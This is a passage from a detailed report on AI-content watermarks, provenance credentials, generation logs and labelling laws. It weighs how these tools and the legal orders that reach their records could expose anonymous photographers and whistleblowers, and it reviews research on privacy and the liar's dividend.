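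Cohen and colleagues' scheme needs more text to identify a customer than to detect that the model was used, so a short excerpt from the statement might show only that AI was involved. They also consider several customers who combine their outputs to confuse the detector. The scheme identifies at least one of them without accusing anyone outside the group, using codes from the film industry, where distributors mark review copies to trace leaks. These guarantees come from mathematical proofs about idealised watermarks, not from tests of a deployed one.

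Using a single watermark both to detect AI text and to identify customers can cause more false detections as customers are added. If the detector flags any text that matches some customer's mark closely enough, each new customer gives human writing another mark to match by chance. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, avoid this by using some tokens for a general mark and the rest for the customer's identity. The detector checks the general mark first, so adding customers no longer makes it more likely to flag human writing.

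Newer designs need much less text, so the main obstacle to tracing a one-page statement is no longer technical. *PURA* hides 36 bits in 200 tokens without changing the model's word probabilities, and recovers the whole message 91.7 per cent of the time. Thirty-six bits can encode about 69 billion numbers. If a provider gave 100 million accounts random numbers from that range, only about one wrong number in 690 would match another account.

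Researchers disagree about how much this threatens ordinary users. *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023) argues that a provider learns nothing unless the customer publishes the text, and that people often publish where others can already identify them, such as on social media. That doesn't help an employee who publishes anonymously to avoid retaliation from managers. Fu and Russell point out that a person who asks a chatbot to rephrase a text to hide their writing style could make it traceable to their account. But they also think that identifying marks, if properly disclosed, could let providers shut down spammers without monitoring every customer's requests. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends anonymising or encrypting the hidden message. Encryption would keep a stranger from reading the account number, but not the provider, which would hold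 the key.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Anthropic introduced Claude's watermark in response to the EU's labelling duty. It applies worldwide, and customers cannot turn it off. Within days of the announcement in August 2026, thousands of people were arguing about it online, and some cancelled their subscriptions. One of the main objections was that the watermark secretly encodes identifying information, which would enable surveillance.

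Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, which appears to rule out a separate key for each customer as well as a hidden account number.

*Watermarks Without Verification*, published in September 2026, argues that outsiders can verify neither the objection that Anthropic's watermark carries information about users nor the company's assurance that it doesn't. The published SynthID-Text method contains no such information, but this does not show whether Anthropic's deployment does, because nobody outside the company can see how many keys exist or who gets which. Only an audit of the keys could settle the matter, and the paper finds that the institutions needed to conduct one are missing. The paper does not accuse Anthropic of lying, and notes that outsiders could check the company's claim that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens,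 which held up.

The paper also maintains that no external test can distinguish a shared key from separate ones, which may be slightly too strong. A fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, so two customers could each send the same prompt thousands of times and compare which words their answers favoured. Similar results would suggest a shared key. But the test would not show whether the provider had given a third customer a special key, perhaps because the police were interested in them. Customers who fear being singled out still have to trust the company or an auditor.

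### What a detected mark proves

Even with a perfect detector, the mark would depend on how many words the model chose, not on who supplied the facts. Anthropic says a Claude translation carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word, while light proofreading may change too few words to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns press officers that a release drafted by a person could carry an AI mark if they use Claude to tidy or translate it. An employee who writes a complaint in Polish and has Claude translate it will therefore publish a strongly marked text, although every allegation is their own. An executive who asks Claude to invent safety figures and copies them into a handwritten report may leave no mark. According to Anthropic's help page, a missing mark does not show that a text was written without AI.

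The detector's statistics are also easy to misread. A p-value is the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high as this one, not the probability that the accused person wrote without AI. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 readers' letters of about 400 tokens, 50 of them written by the watermarked model. A detector that catches 57 per cent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will flag about 28 of the 50 and about 10 of the remaining 950, so roughly a quarter of the flagged letters will have been wrongly flagged. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) conclude in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that watermarks are weak evidence about a single text and more useful for measuring how much AI content is in circulation.

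People can also remove a mark deliberately by rewriting the text completely or translating it by other means. *Watermarks Without Verification* describes a theoretical result that anyone who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves quality. It also reports that a supposed removal tool gained more than 10,000 endorsements within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Removal gives the most deniability to people who prepare for detection. An employee who trusted such a tool might publish the statement with the mark intact, while a well-resourced propagandist would have time to check.

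People can also forge watermarks, which Dathathri and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of watermarks like theirs. If somebody added an AI mark to the genuine protest photograph, the officer's lawyer could call the picture a fabrication. The plant's managers could use the same method to discredit a complaint that the employee wrote without AI. Forgery is more dangerous when marks identify users, because a forger who could imitate one customer's mark could frame that customer for a threat or a libel. But the possibility of forgery also lets a person whom the provider has traced correctly claim that somebody framed them.

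Checking the file's signed credential as well may not settle such cases, because the credential and the watermark can contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI-generated images valid Content Credentials that mentioned only human editing, while the pixels still carried an AI watermark. The credential and the watermark each passed their separate checks. A joint check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including those with contradictory evidence. But all the images were AI-generated, so the experiment did not test whether the check could recognise a genuine photograph with a forged watermark. For the protest photograph, the joint check might reveal a conflict without showing whether the credential or the watermark was false.

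A better watermark would be hard to forge, survive ordinary changes such as resizing, and let anyone check it. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) found no existing scheme with all three properties. Signed metadata is too easy to lose. Image watermarks survive more changes, but companies keep the detectors private because publishing them would weaken security. Fairoze and colleagues prove that a watermark containing a signed description of the picture could combine all three properties. However, they find that attackers can trick current image models into giving matching descriptions to two different pictures.

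### Records of what a model generated

Investigators who find a shared-key watermark in the employee's statement learn which company's log might lead to the account, but not the employee's name. Logs also work without a watermark, but Dathathri and colleagues warn that logging raises privacy concerns because the provider has to store every interaction.

Manifest repositories use fingerprints to find pictures that have lost their credentials. An AI provider can also use them to store less, by keeping only a fingerprint of each output and discarding the output itself. Platforms already use fingerprints to recognise known images of child sexual abuse without distributing copies. Fairoze and colleagues say that fingerprints partly address the privacy problem.

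Storing fingerprints instead of drafts gives the employee only limited protection. A thief would struggle to reconstruct the drafts from stolen fingerprints alone, but the employee has published the final text, so anyone with the fingerprints can compute that text's fingerprint and look for the nearest match. If each entry also contains an account number, the match leads to the employee. A fingerprint that captures meaning may even match a paraphrase that has lost its watermark. Approximate matching also causes errors, since two workers who ask for help describing the same leak may receive similar drafts.

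A generation log can protect the company as well as expose its customers. In *On Attribution of Deepfakes* (2020), originally titled "Not My Deepfake", Zhang, Zhou and colleagues proposed using a log to protect the company. They first tried to trace fake faces to the model that made them. Image generators at the time turned a random input, called a seed, into a picture. For each candidate model, the method searched for the seed that reproduced the picture most closely, and it identified the right model out of three 97.62 per cent of the time.

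However, the method could not clear a developer. Zhang and colleagues showed that a person who controls some generators' random inputs can make them produce any picture. A malicious person could therefore find inputs that made an innocent developer's model reproduce a deepfake, and present them as proof that the model created it.

One proposed system records each picture when it is generated. Whoever generates the picture adds an entry to a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and nobody can alter unnoticed. The entry contains the time, a hash of the model, the seed, a hash of the picture and that person's signature. Before accepting the entry, the other computers run the same model with the same seed and check that they get the same picture. If somebody later accuses a developer of making a deepfake, the developer can point out that the record contains no such picture.

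Zhang and colleagues acknowledged practical obstacles, including the computing power needed to generate every picture again. A missing entry doesn't prove the developer's denial, because a dishonest developer could run the model privately and record nothing. The record therefore clears a developer only if people have reason to believe it is complete. Even then, an exact search would miss a slightly altered copy, because changing a single pixel changes the hash.

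A complete generation log can reduce users' privacy. Zhang and colleagues say their approach depends on people willingly and openly letting others monitor all legitimate uses of the model. In their design, whoever generates a picture signs its entry, so a person who signed all their pictures with one key would link them in a public record, much as the shared certificate linked the protest picture to the wedding picture. They also warn that governments could misuse attribution technology to justify censorship.

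A private log would hide these links from the public, but a provider that used it to deny having generated a text would still have a reason to keep it indefinitely. If the company deleted its logs after 30 days, the employee would be safer, but the company could no longer use them to show that its model did not write a poison recipe that surfaced a year later.

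## What labelling laws require and who can be compelled to identify a user

The employee's exposure depends partly on whether any law requires the AI company to keep such a log, and partly on who can demand it. Labelling laws in Europe and California focus on identifying the tool that made the content. China's rules, and to a lesser degree India's, also link the content to the person who used the tool. Evidence laws let police, regulators and litigants demand any records a custodian has stored, whatever its reason for keeping them.

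### Europe marks the output and leaves out the user

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that deadline has passed.

Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) approved in July, the duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content". Providers should not process information about the creator for marking or detection, and they should delete any other personal data as soon as detection is complete. They do not have to keep a full history of the file. The guidelines interpret the Act and do not bind the courts, but national authorities will probably follow them.

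European law doesn't require the photographer's phone to sign anything, because the duty doesn't cover recordings that AI has not generated or manipulated. It also doesn't cover minor crops, lightening or the blurring of faces. The guidelines exempt AI translations too, so the mark on Claude's translations comes from how Anthropic built its watermark, not from EU law. Anthropic could switch the watermark off for translations, but it would first need a reliable way to recognise them.

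The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out the technical detail. Signing it is voluntary, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that companies that choose another method must show that it is adequate. By 18 November the Code had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

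Under the Code, providers must record in any file that can carry metadata whether AI generated or manipulated it, and must sign and time-stamp that record. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA's technology currently meets this requirement. The Code encourages providers to add the company's name, the AI system's name and the time of creation, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. If a user asks to be named, the Code recommends putting the name in a separate field. A European mark on an AI-generated picture should therefore identify the company as signer and leave the user out, unless the user asks to be named.

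Plain text can't carry metadata, so providers must watermark it once it exceeds 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a provider may restrict the text detector to verified experts. Under the Code, these experts include law enforcement, regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups, who all get free and unlimited use. The plant's managers would not qualify, although a willing researcher could run the check for them.

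Anyone who runs a check can ask for the result as a signed download containing a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. The download is transferable proof of the result, so a newspaper that checked the employee's statement could pass it to the plant's lawyers, who could show it in court even if they never had access to the detector. The signature proves only that the detector returned that result, so a false positive would also have a valid signature.

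Providers must delete content submitted to a detector immediately after the check, though they may keep minimal data such as traffic logs for a limited period to prevent abuse. A provider that retires a detector must replace it with one that still recognises old marks, and a provider that closes down must give its detector to the authorities. The employee therefore cannot count on the mark becoming unreadable if the company fails.

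### Optional logs and compulsory terms

According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the first draft of the Code required companies to keep fingerprints or logs "where necessary", but the final version makes both optional. A company that keeps them must restrict them to outputs, respect the protection of journalists' sources, and give users control over what it stores and for how long. It must also delete logged outputs once they have served their purpose. The Code states that this measure does not create "a general commitment to log, monitor, or retain prompts".

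The distinction between prompts and outputs matters to the employee because a prompt may contain identifying details that the output leaves out. The prompt for an output about a leaking valve, for example, might include "I'm on the night shift and my supervisor told me to sign the inspection sheet anyway". Wilson Sonsini observes that the Code does not explain in detail how privacy-preserving logs should work. The Code's limits on logs for marking also do not prevent a company from keeping prompts for other purposes, such as investigating abuse.

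Signatories must also use their terms or documentation to forbid users from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks, with exceptions for legitimate processing such as security audits and research. If the employee exports the draft as a PDF, the tool should attach signed metadata, and copying the words into a blank document to remove it could breach the terms. The likely penalty is a closed account, since the Code makes this a matter of contract, not a crime. The Code does not require the clause to cover watermarks, so rewriting a plain-text draft until its watermark disappears would breach the terms only if the company had gone further than the Code requires.

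Article 50(4) separately requires visible labels on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, those matters include environmental protection and consumer safety, so the plant statement could qualify. But the duty covers only professional use, and it does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can meet that condition by identifying its responsible editor, without recording who supplied the statement.

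### California separates the system from the person

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) distinguishes provenance data about users from provenance data about systems. Personal provenance data includes personal information and any unique device, system or service information "reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". System provenance data covers information such as the type of device or AI system, provided it cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user.

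The Act's first duties took effect on 2 August 2026, after a delay. They apply to AI providers with more than a million monthly users and cover images, video and audio, but not text, so they don't cover the employee's statement. Each provider must offer a free detector for its own output. The detector must report system provenance data and withhold personal provenance data, according to the news site TechInformed.

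The provider must also put a hidden disclosure in each file, with its own name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. A stranger can't identify the customer from that identifier, but a provider whose database matches it to an account could. The same identifier may therefore be system data for a stranger but personal data for the provider.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extends the Act to platforms and cameras. From January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data and show it to users, including the system or device name and any digital signature, as CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) summarises. They may not knowingly strip it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2713* (2026) has since amended the rules on system provenance data. Cameras first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must record their maker,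 model and the time by default, but not a serial number, and must leave the user a choice.

Platforms have so far protected the photographer by accident when they discarded manifests, and the rule against stripping could end that protection. A platform that must keep the signature must also keep the certificate. If the phone uses one certificate for all its pictures, that certificate is the kind of unique device information that California treats as personal. The platform could leave it out of its own display, but anyone who downloaded the file could still read it. California's distinction protects the photographer well only if the phone's designers have already ensured that the certificate can't be used to link pictures.

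### China and India move closer to the user

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. The hidden label marks the content as synthetic and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms that distribute the file add their own name or code and another reference number.

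None of these fields identifies the user, but Chinese providers often know who the user is. China's rules on "deep synthesis" services, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. If the provider's records connect a reference number to an account, the police can identify the user behind a file with one request to the provider.

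A provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and the user agreement has made clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months, so asking for an unlabelled file leaves a more durable record than accepting a labelled one. This helps catch people who pass off fabrications as real, but people with innocent reasons for omitting the label leave the same record. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, which is a broader prohibition than the European Code's contract terms.

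India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the system that made it. They may not let users remove the label or the metadata. Large social media companies must also ask users to declare whether their uploads are synthetic.

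The identifier points to the tool, as in Europe, but the rules also cover the person who used it. Services must warn users that unlawful synthetic content may lead to their identity being disclosed, in accordance with the law, to a victim who complains. Disclosure could help a woman who finds a fake sexual video of herself and whose main obstacle is the creator's anonymity. It also gives a dishonest complainant a reason to call a genuine recording synthetic, because the complaint could reveal who posted it. How often that happens will depend on how carefully companies and courts examine complaints before disclosing anything.

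Earlier Indian rules go further, requiring large messaging services to be able to identify the first person in India to send a particular message if a court or authorised official orders it. WhatsApp has challenged this requirement in the Delhi High Court, arguing that complying would undermine encryption for everyone.

### What each custodian has

A labelling law governs what a company must put in a file, but investigators are often more interested in the records the company keeps elsewhere.

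| Custodian | Records it may hold | What it cannot reveal if it never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate issuer | Customer or device account, certificate serial numbers, dates of issue | The pictures, because the phone signs them itself |
| Device maker | Serial number, sale, warranty, user account, cloud backups | Pictures that stayed on the phone; who was holding it |
| AI provider | Name, payment details, network addresses, stored prompts and outputs | Conversations it did not store; later edits made elsewhere |
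| Manifest repository | Manifests, uploaders' accounts, records of searches | Fields that somebody removed before uploading |
| Platform | The uploaded file, the account, times and network addresses | The uploader's source |
| Detector operator | Network addresses and times of checks | The author, if the mark contains no user information |

Investigators can also turn to time-stamping authorities. A time-stamping authority never sees the protest picture, but police who have it can compute the hash that the phone sent and ask the authority which network address submitted it. If the authority keeps its request records, the address might lead to the photographer's mobile connection, even when the phone used a single-use certificate.

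Device makers have long dealt with such requests. Many colour laser printers print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on each page that encodes the printer's serial number and often the time of printing. In 2004, Xerox researcher Peter Crean told PC World that the pattern was a trail back to the owner, "like a license plate". The dots were meant to catch counterfeiters, but they mark every page, including leaked memos. They identify the printer, so investigators need sales or office records to link it to a person.

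### Which orders can reach the records

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets investigators use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses from the providers it covers. To obtain the contents of communications, they generally need a warrant, which a judge must approve. Courts have had little opportunity to decide how the Act applies to chatbot conversations, but investigators can obtain them with a warrant either way.

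The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, makes a similar distinction. A prosecutor in one member state can order a covered service in another to hand over subscriber data, or data needed only to identify a user, for any criminal offence. An order for content requires a judge and, in most cases, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers services that let users communicate or that store users' data as a main feature, so it could apply to a manifest repository.

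Identity is therefore easier to obtain than content on both sides of the Atlantic. The law treats a name as less sensitive than a conversation, which makes sense when investigators know the suspect and want to read their messages. But the photographer and the employee have already published the content, so only their names are still secret.

Journalists can often refuse to name a source, and European law requires states to protect that right. But AI companies and certificate issuers are not journalists. If an employee gives the statement to a reporter, a request to the AI company could bypass the reporter and the protection that comes with them. The Code's reference to source protection may limit what a signatory logs, but it gives the signatory no right to withhold a log when served with a valid order.

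Regulators have a narrower power. The EU's AI Office can demand information from the AI providers it supervises and, if a provider refuses, impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the provider's average daily income or turnover. It may use that information only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an inspection of how a company assigns its watermark keys should not become a search for the employee.

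Private parties such as the plant can also sue an unknown "John Doe" for defamation and ask the court to make the AI company or platform identify the author. Many American courts follow the test from *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision. The plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous speaker, specify the statements at issue and produce enough evidence to support the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. An employee whose statement is true has a good chance of staying anonymous under this test if the notice reaches them and they can afford a lawyer.

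Governments can sometimes demand a user's identity without a judge's prior approval. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security sent Meta administrative subpoenas, which officials can issue themselves, for the identities behind accounts that posted about immigration officers in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania. The account holder challenged them in court, and the department withdrew them in January 2026. A custodian gives its users the chance to challenge a demand if it notifies them before complying, but it may choose not to, or a court may forbid it.

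### From a prompt to an account

In October 2025 Forbes reported on what appeared to be the first known federal warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. An undercover agent had been talking to a suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts. One was about a meeting between Sherlock Holmes and Q from Star Trek. The warrant covered information about the account behind the prompts, including names, payment data and other conversations, and OpenAI supplied data.

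The search started with a person's words and sought their identity, which is the kind of search the employee has to fear. But the agent had the exact prompts, and the investigators had already learned enough from the suspect's own conversation to identify him. The case shows that such a warrant can succeed as a legal demand. It is weaker evidence that police could find the author of an edited statement, because they would not know the prompts and the provider would have to search millions of outputs for approximate matches.

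A court can also order a provider to keep records it had promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order overrode that schedule for most consumer accounts and many business customers. It did not cover Enterprise customers or those with a zero-data-retention agreement, whose outputs OpenAI did not store.

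The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI kept the data it had already set aside. In November Judge Wang ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026, reasoning partly that users had submitted their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

The publishers were looking for copied articles, not trying to identify users, and the court restricted who could see the sample. But removing names does not always anonymise a conversation. A draft that describes a particular valve at a chemical plant could identify its author to anyone who works there. If an employee deleted their chats in June 2025, relying on the promise that they would be erased within 30 days, a copy would still have been in storage months later because of a lawsuit that had nothing to do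 with them.

### Records that never existed

In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed the maker of the messaging app Signal for information about two phone numbers. One had no account, and for the other the company could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected, because it had designed the service to store almost nothing else. A certificate issuer that kept no record linking certificates to phones, or an AI provider that stored no conversations, could give a similar answer about the protest picture.

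That answer covers only the past, since a company may be ordered to start keeping records. In 2021, Proton, a Swiss email company that did not log its users' network addresses by default, received an order to start logging a French climate activist's account. French police had made the request through Swiss authorities, and Proton complied because it had no legal means of appeal. The logged address helped the police identify the activist. If its country's law allows, a company that issues certificates or generates text could likewise be ordered to log one named account or every request from a particular area. This would not help trace the picture that the photographer has already signed, but it might help trace later ones.

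## Arguments for deniable records and the problem of false denials

A court cannot make a company hand over a record that never existed, so the photographer and the employee would be safest if their tools produced less evidence. Privacy scholars have offered several reasons for wanting this. Some favour limiting access to copies of a file, while others favour limiting the proof that a copy is genuine. If the newspaper takes the protest picture off its website, fewer people can find it, but every remaining copy still has a valid signature. Strangers could still see the picture and recognise a jacket reflected in the shop window even if the signature stopped proving anything.

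### Forgetting, context and obscurity

Mayer-Schönberger argues in *Useful Void* (2007) that for millennia people forgot most things because remembering took effort. Cheap storage, easy retrieval and global access have reversed this, and people now keep their photographs because choosing which ones to delete takes too long. Schneier, in *Teaching Computers How to Forget*, quotes Mayer-Schönberger's fear that others could combine years of impulsive comments into a picture of a person, and that people who expect this will speak and act less freely. Mayer-Schönberger concludes that law and software together should make forgetting the default again.

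His argument mainly supports limiting access. An employer who searches a job applicant's old posts does not check signatures, and would react to an unsigned post much as they would to a signed one. The argument supports limiting proof in fewer cases, where somebody has to convince a sceptic. Human memories usually fade enough for people to dispute them before they disappear, and people can similarly dispute a picture whose signature has lapsed.

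In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), by contrast, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that every social setting has norms about who may share what information with whom, and on what terms. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that the doctor will not tell the patient's employer. In her view, sharing information in a way that breaks these norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. She therefore judges a new technology by whether the information flows it creates fit the norms of the settings where people use it.

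The most direct argument for limiting proof is that signatures change the terms on which people speak in confidence. When a source confides in a journalist, the journalist knows who is speaking, but anyone the journalist tells has only the journalist's word. If the file is signed, anyone who obtains it can be as certain of the source's identity as the journalist was. Lasting proof is the norm in other settings, such as contracts and police custody records. Nissenbaum favors established norms by default but does not treat them as final. If forged pictures became common enough, a newsroom could argue that signing serves the purposes of news better than the old custom did.

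In *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman discuss information that is public but hard to find or understand. They assume that people rely on this obscurity every day, for instance when they talk in a restaurant. Online, information is obscure if it lacks at least one of four things: visibility to search engines, open access, a link to an identified person, or a meaning that outsiders can grasp. A tool that supplies what was missing can harm someone without revealing a secret, so Hartzog and Stutzman want courts and designers to protect obscurity. Hartzog developed the idea further with the philosopher Evan Selinger.

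Most of their proposals concern access, but the link to an identified person exposed the photographer, and that link outlasts the signing certificate. The obscurity argument therefore favours credentials that nobody can use to connect two pictures, whether or not each picture can still be proved genuine.

### Records kept as alibis

Chesney and Citron (2019) argue in *Deep Fakes* that if anyone could cheaply fake a video of anyone else, people who could not show where they were at a given moment would be at greater risk than those who could. They therefore expect companies to meet the demand for proof by selling "immutable life logs", unalterable records of a customer's movements, surroundings and perhaps conversations. Politicians and celebrities might buy them to protect their reputations. Employers might require them for some staff, partly to protect the organisation and partly to catch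 misconduct.

Each new customer of a life-logging service would make the holdouts look as though they had something to hide, and customers' devices would record the holdouts anyway. The supplier would own a database it might be tempted to sell, and police with legal authority could search it for evidence of one offence and find evidence of others. Chesney and Citron urge caution, although they accept that life logs might do more good than harm if legislation strictly controlled access to the data.

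Innocent people need a way to show that incriminating content is fake. In an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal seriously damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks by journalists reduced the harm.

A deniable life log would be useless as an alibi, because an alibi has to convince strangers. Chesney and Citron's argument therefore supports limiting how much a log contains and who can open it, but not weakening the proof that it is authentic.

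### How a voluntary credential becomes compulsory

Holdouts face pressure to disclose even when no one orders them to. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explains this with a standard example from economics. A buyer knows that a crate holds at most 100 oranges but cannot open it before delivery. The seller may stay silent about the number but faces stiff penalties for lying.

1. A seller with 100 oranges says so, because the buyer would take silence to mean fewer.
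2. Silence now means 99 at most, so a seller with 99 oranges also speaks up.
3. The same reasoning applies to 98, then 97, and so on down to a seller with a single orange.

Economists call this unravelling. Peppet thought that cheap, verifiable personal data would cause privacy to unravel in this way, and his examples include drivers who let insurers monitor them for discounts of up to 25 per cent. A company installing iris scanners in Leon, Mexico, expected everyone to join eventually, and its chief development officer said that "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

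Signed photographs could unravel in the same way. Suppose that 90 per cent of the pictures a newsroom receives are genuine and that nobody can sign a fake. If g is the share of genuine pictures and s is the share of genuine pictures that carry a signature, then the chance that an unsigned picture is genuine is

g(1 − s) / [g(1 − s) + (1 − g)].

| Genuine pictures that carry a signature | Chance that an unsigned picture is genuine |
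|---|---|
| None | 90 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 8 per cent |

An editor who makes this calculation will trust the photographer's unsigned picture less each year, although the photographer's behaviour hasn't changed. The editor cannot tell that the photographer left off the signature out of fear of the police.

Some advocates of provenance have reason to encourage suspicion of unsigned content. Susser and colleagues point out that, to deter people from stripping signed metadata, a checker would have to treat its absence as a reason for doubt, so people would have to sign genuine content too.

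The buyer of an orange crate knows that the seller could have spoken, but a newsroom with an unsigned photograph doesn't know whether the photographer could have signed it or whether a platform removed the signature afterwards. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube together labelled only 61 per cent of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin, and commonly stripped the signals. While platforms behave like this, a missing credential proves little. California's coming ban on stripping will preserve more evidence, but it will also make a missing credential more suspicious.

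Labels on AI content can have the opposite effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which warnings on some items made people believe the unlabelled items more, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy. People who expect fakes to be labelled may therefore trust both the photographer's unsigned picture and an unlabelled forgery. Suspicion seems more likely when people know that real and artificial work are mixed together and cannot tell them apart. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes this situation in Amazon's bookshop, where people can suspect any title without verifiable provenance.

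Peppet discusses three legal responses to unravelling, which he calls "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use" rules. Applied to credentials, a "don't ask" rule could stop a newspaper from demanding a signature. A "don't tell" rule would stop photographers from offering one, which would harm those who want credit for their work. A "don't use" rule could forbid a platform from ranking a picture lower because it has no credential. None of these rules could control what a reader privately concludes from a missing signature.

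### The ACLU's objections

Gillmor and Stanley (2024), in *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation*, set out the objections of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. They worry that if signing became standard, a small group of cryptographic authorities would decide which cameras and editing programs count as trustworthy. Software that a talented teenager wrote at home would not qualify, so people would have to use products from companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple to be believed. C2PA's trust list gives this objection some support, because even established makers such as Leica, Nikon and Canon can find themselves outside the conformance programme, and an independent developer would have a poor chance of getting in.

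Gillmor and Stanley also point out that witnesses in poor neighbourhoods or developing countries may not be able to afford phones that sign pictures, and viewers might then dismiss their videos of police abuse as untrusted. These witnesses' recordings are often the ones that matter most. Cheap phones may gain the feature in time, but until they do, people who can't afford a more expensive phone will face the most suspicion.

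Their third concern is editing. A person who has filmed police brutality may want to hear the officers' account before revealing that a recording exists, so the officers cannot adjust their story to fit it. If trusted editing is possible only on a company's servers, the police might obtain the recording from the company before then. This is an argument for limiting access to the file, since the witness wants the recording to be as convincing as possible when it appears.

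Gillmor and Stanley doubt that signatures would stop forgers, who could extract a camera's key or point a genuine camera at a high-quality screen showing a fake. They think people will go on judging pictures by who posted them, whether that person has a reason to lie, and whether anyone disputes them. Newspapers and courts still use photographs decades after Photoshop appeared, and Gillmor and Stanley expect the public to adapt to AI fakes as well.

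However, the public may adapt by believing less of everything, which is what a guilty person would want. Chesney and Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", argue that it grows as people learn about deepfakes, because a sceptical audience is more willing to doubt genuine recordings too.

### How much a false denial gains

The main experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some participants read a transcript, and in two of the experiments others watched the video.

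Most participants then either saw no response from the politician or read a false claim, written by the researchers, that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim sowed doubt by stressing how hard it is to know what is true, while the other blamed political opponents. Afterward, participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The researchers measured changes in support in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.2 would raise an average person's support above that of about 58 per cent of the group.

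| Study | People | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2021 | 2,503 | False claim or silence, text and video | Text: +0.19 for sowing doubt, +0.15 for blaming opponents. Video: no clear gain |
| 2, spring 2021 | 2,518 | False claim or silence, text, with a fact-check for some | Gain of 0.08 from sowing doubt, which a fact-check removed |
| 3, October 2021 | 2,996 | Sowing doubt, plain denial or apology, text | Sowing doubt beat an apology by 0.10 |
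| 4, November 2022 | 4,432 | Repeat of Study 1 | Text: +0.24 and +0.21. Video: +0.14 for blaming opponents only |
| 5, November 2022 | 2,838 | False claim or silence, text | Belief that the politician made the remark fell from 44 per cent to 35 or 36 per cent |

In the combined text results, politicians gained 0.17 standard deviations of support by sowing doubt and 0.21 by blaming opponents. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.17 standard deviations even among supporters of the other party. In Study 1, the false claims reduced the share of people who opposed the politician from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent.

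Two findings make the dividend look less like a product of new technology. In Study 3, calling the story misinformation worked only slightly better than simply denying it, and the difference could easily be due to chance, so politicians may gain from lying much as they always have. The studies before Study 5 also found no clear drop in belief in the scandal, although Schiff and colleagues think their earlier questions may have been ambiguous. Some people may have rewarded the politician for fighting back without believing the denial.

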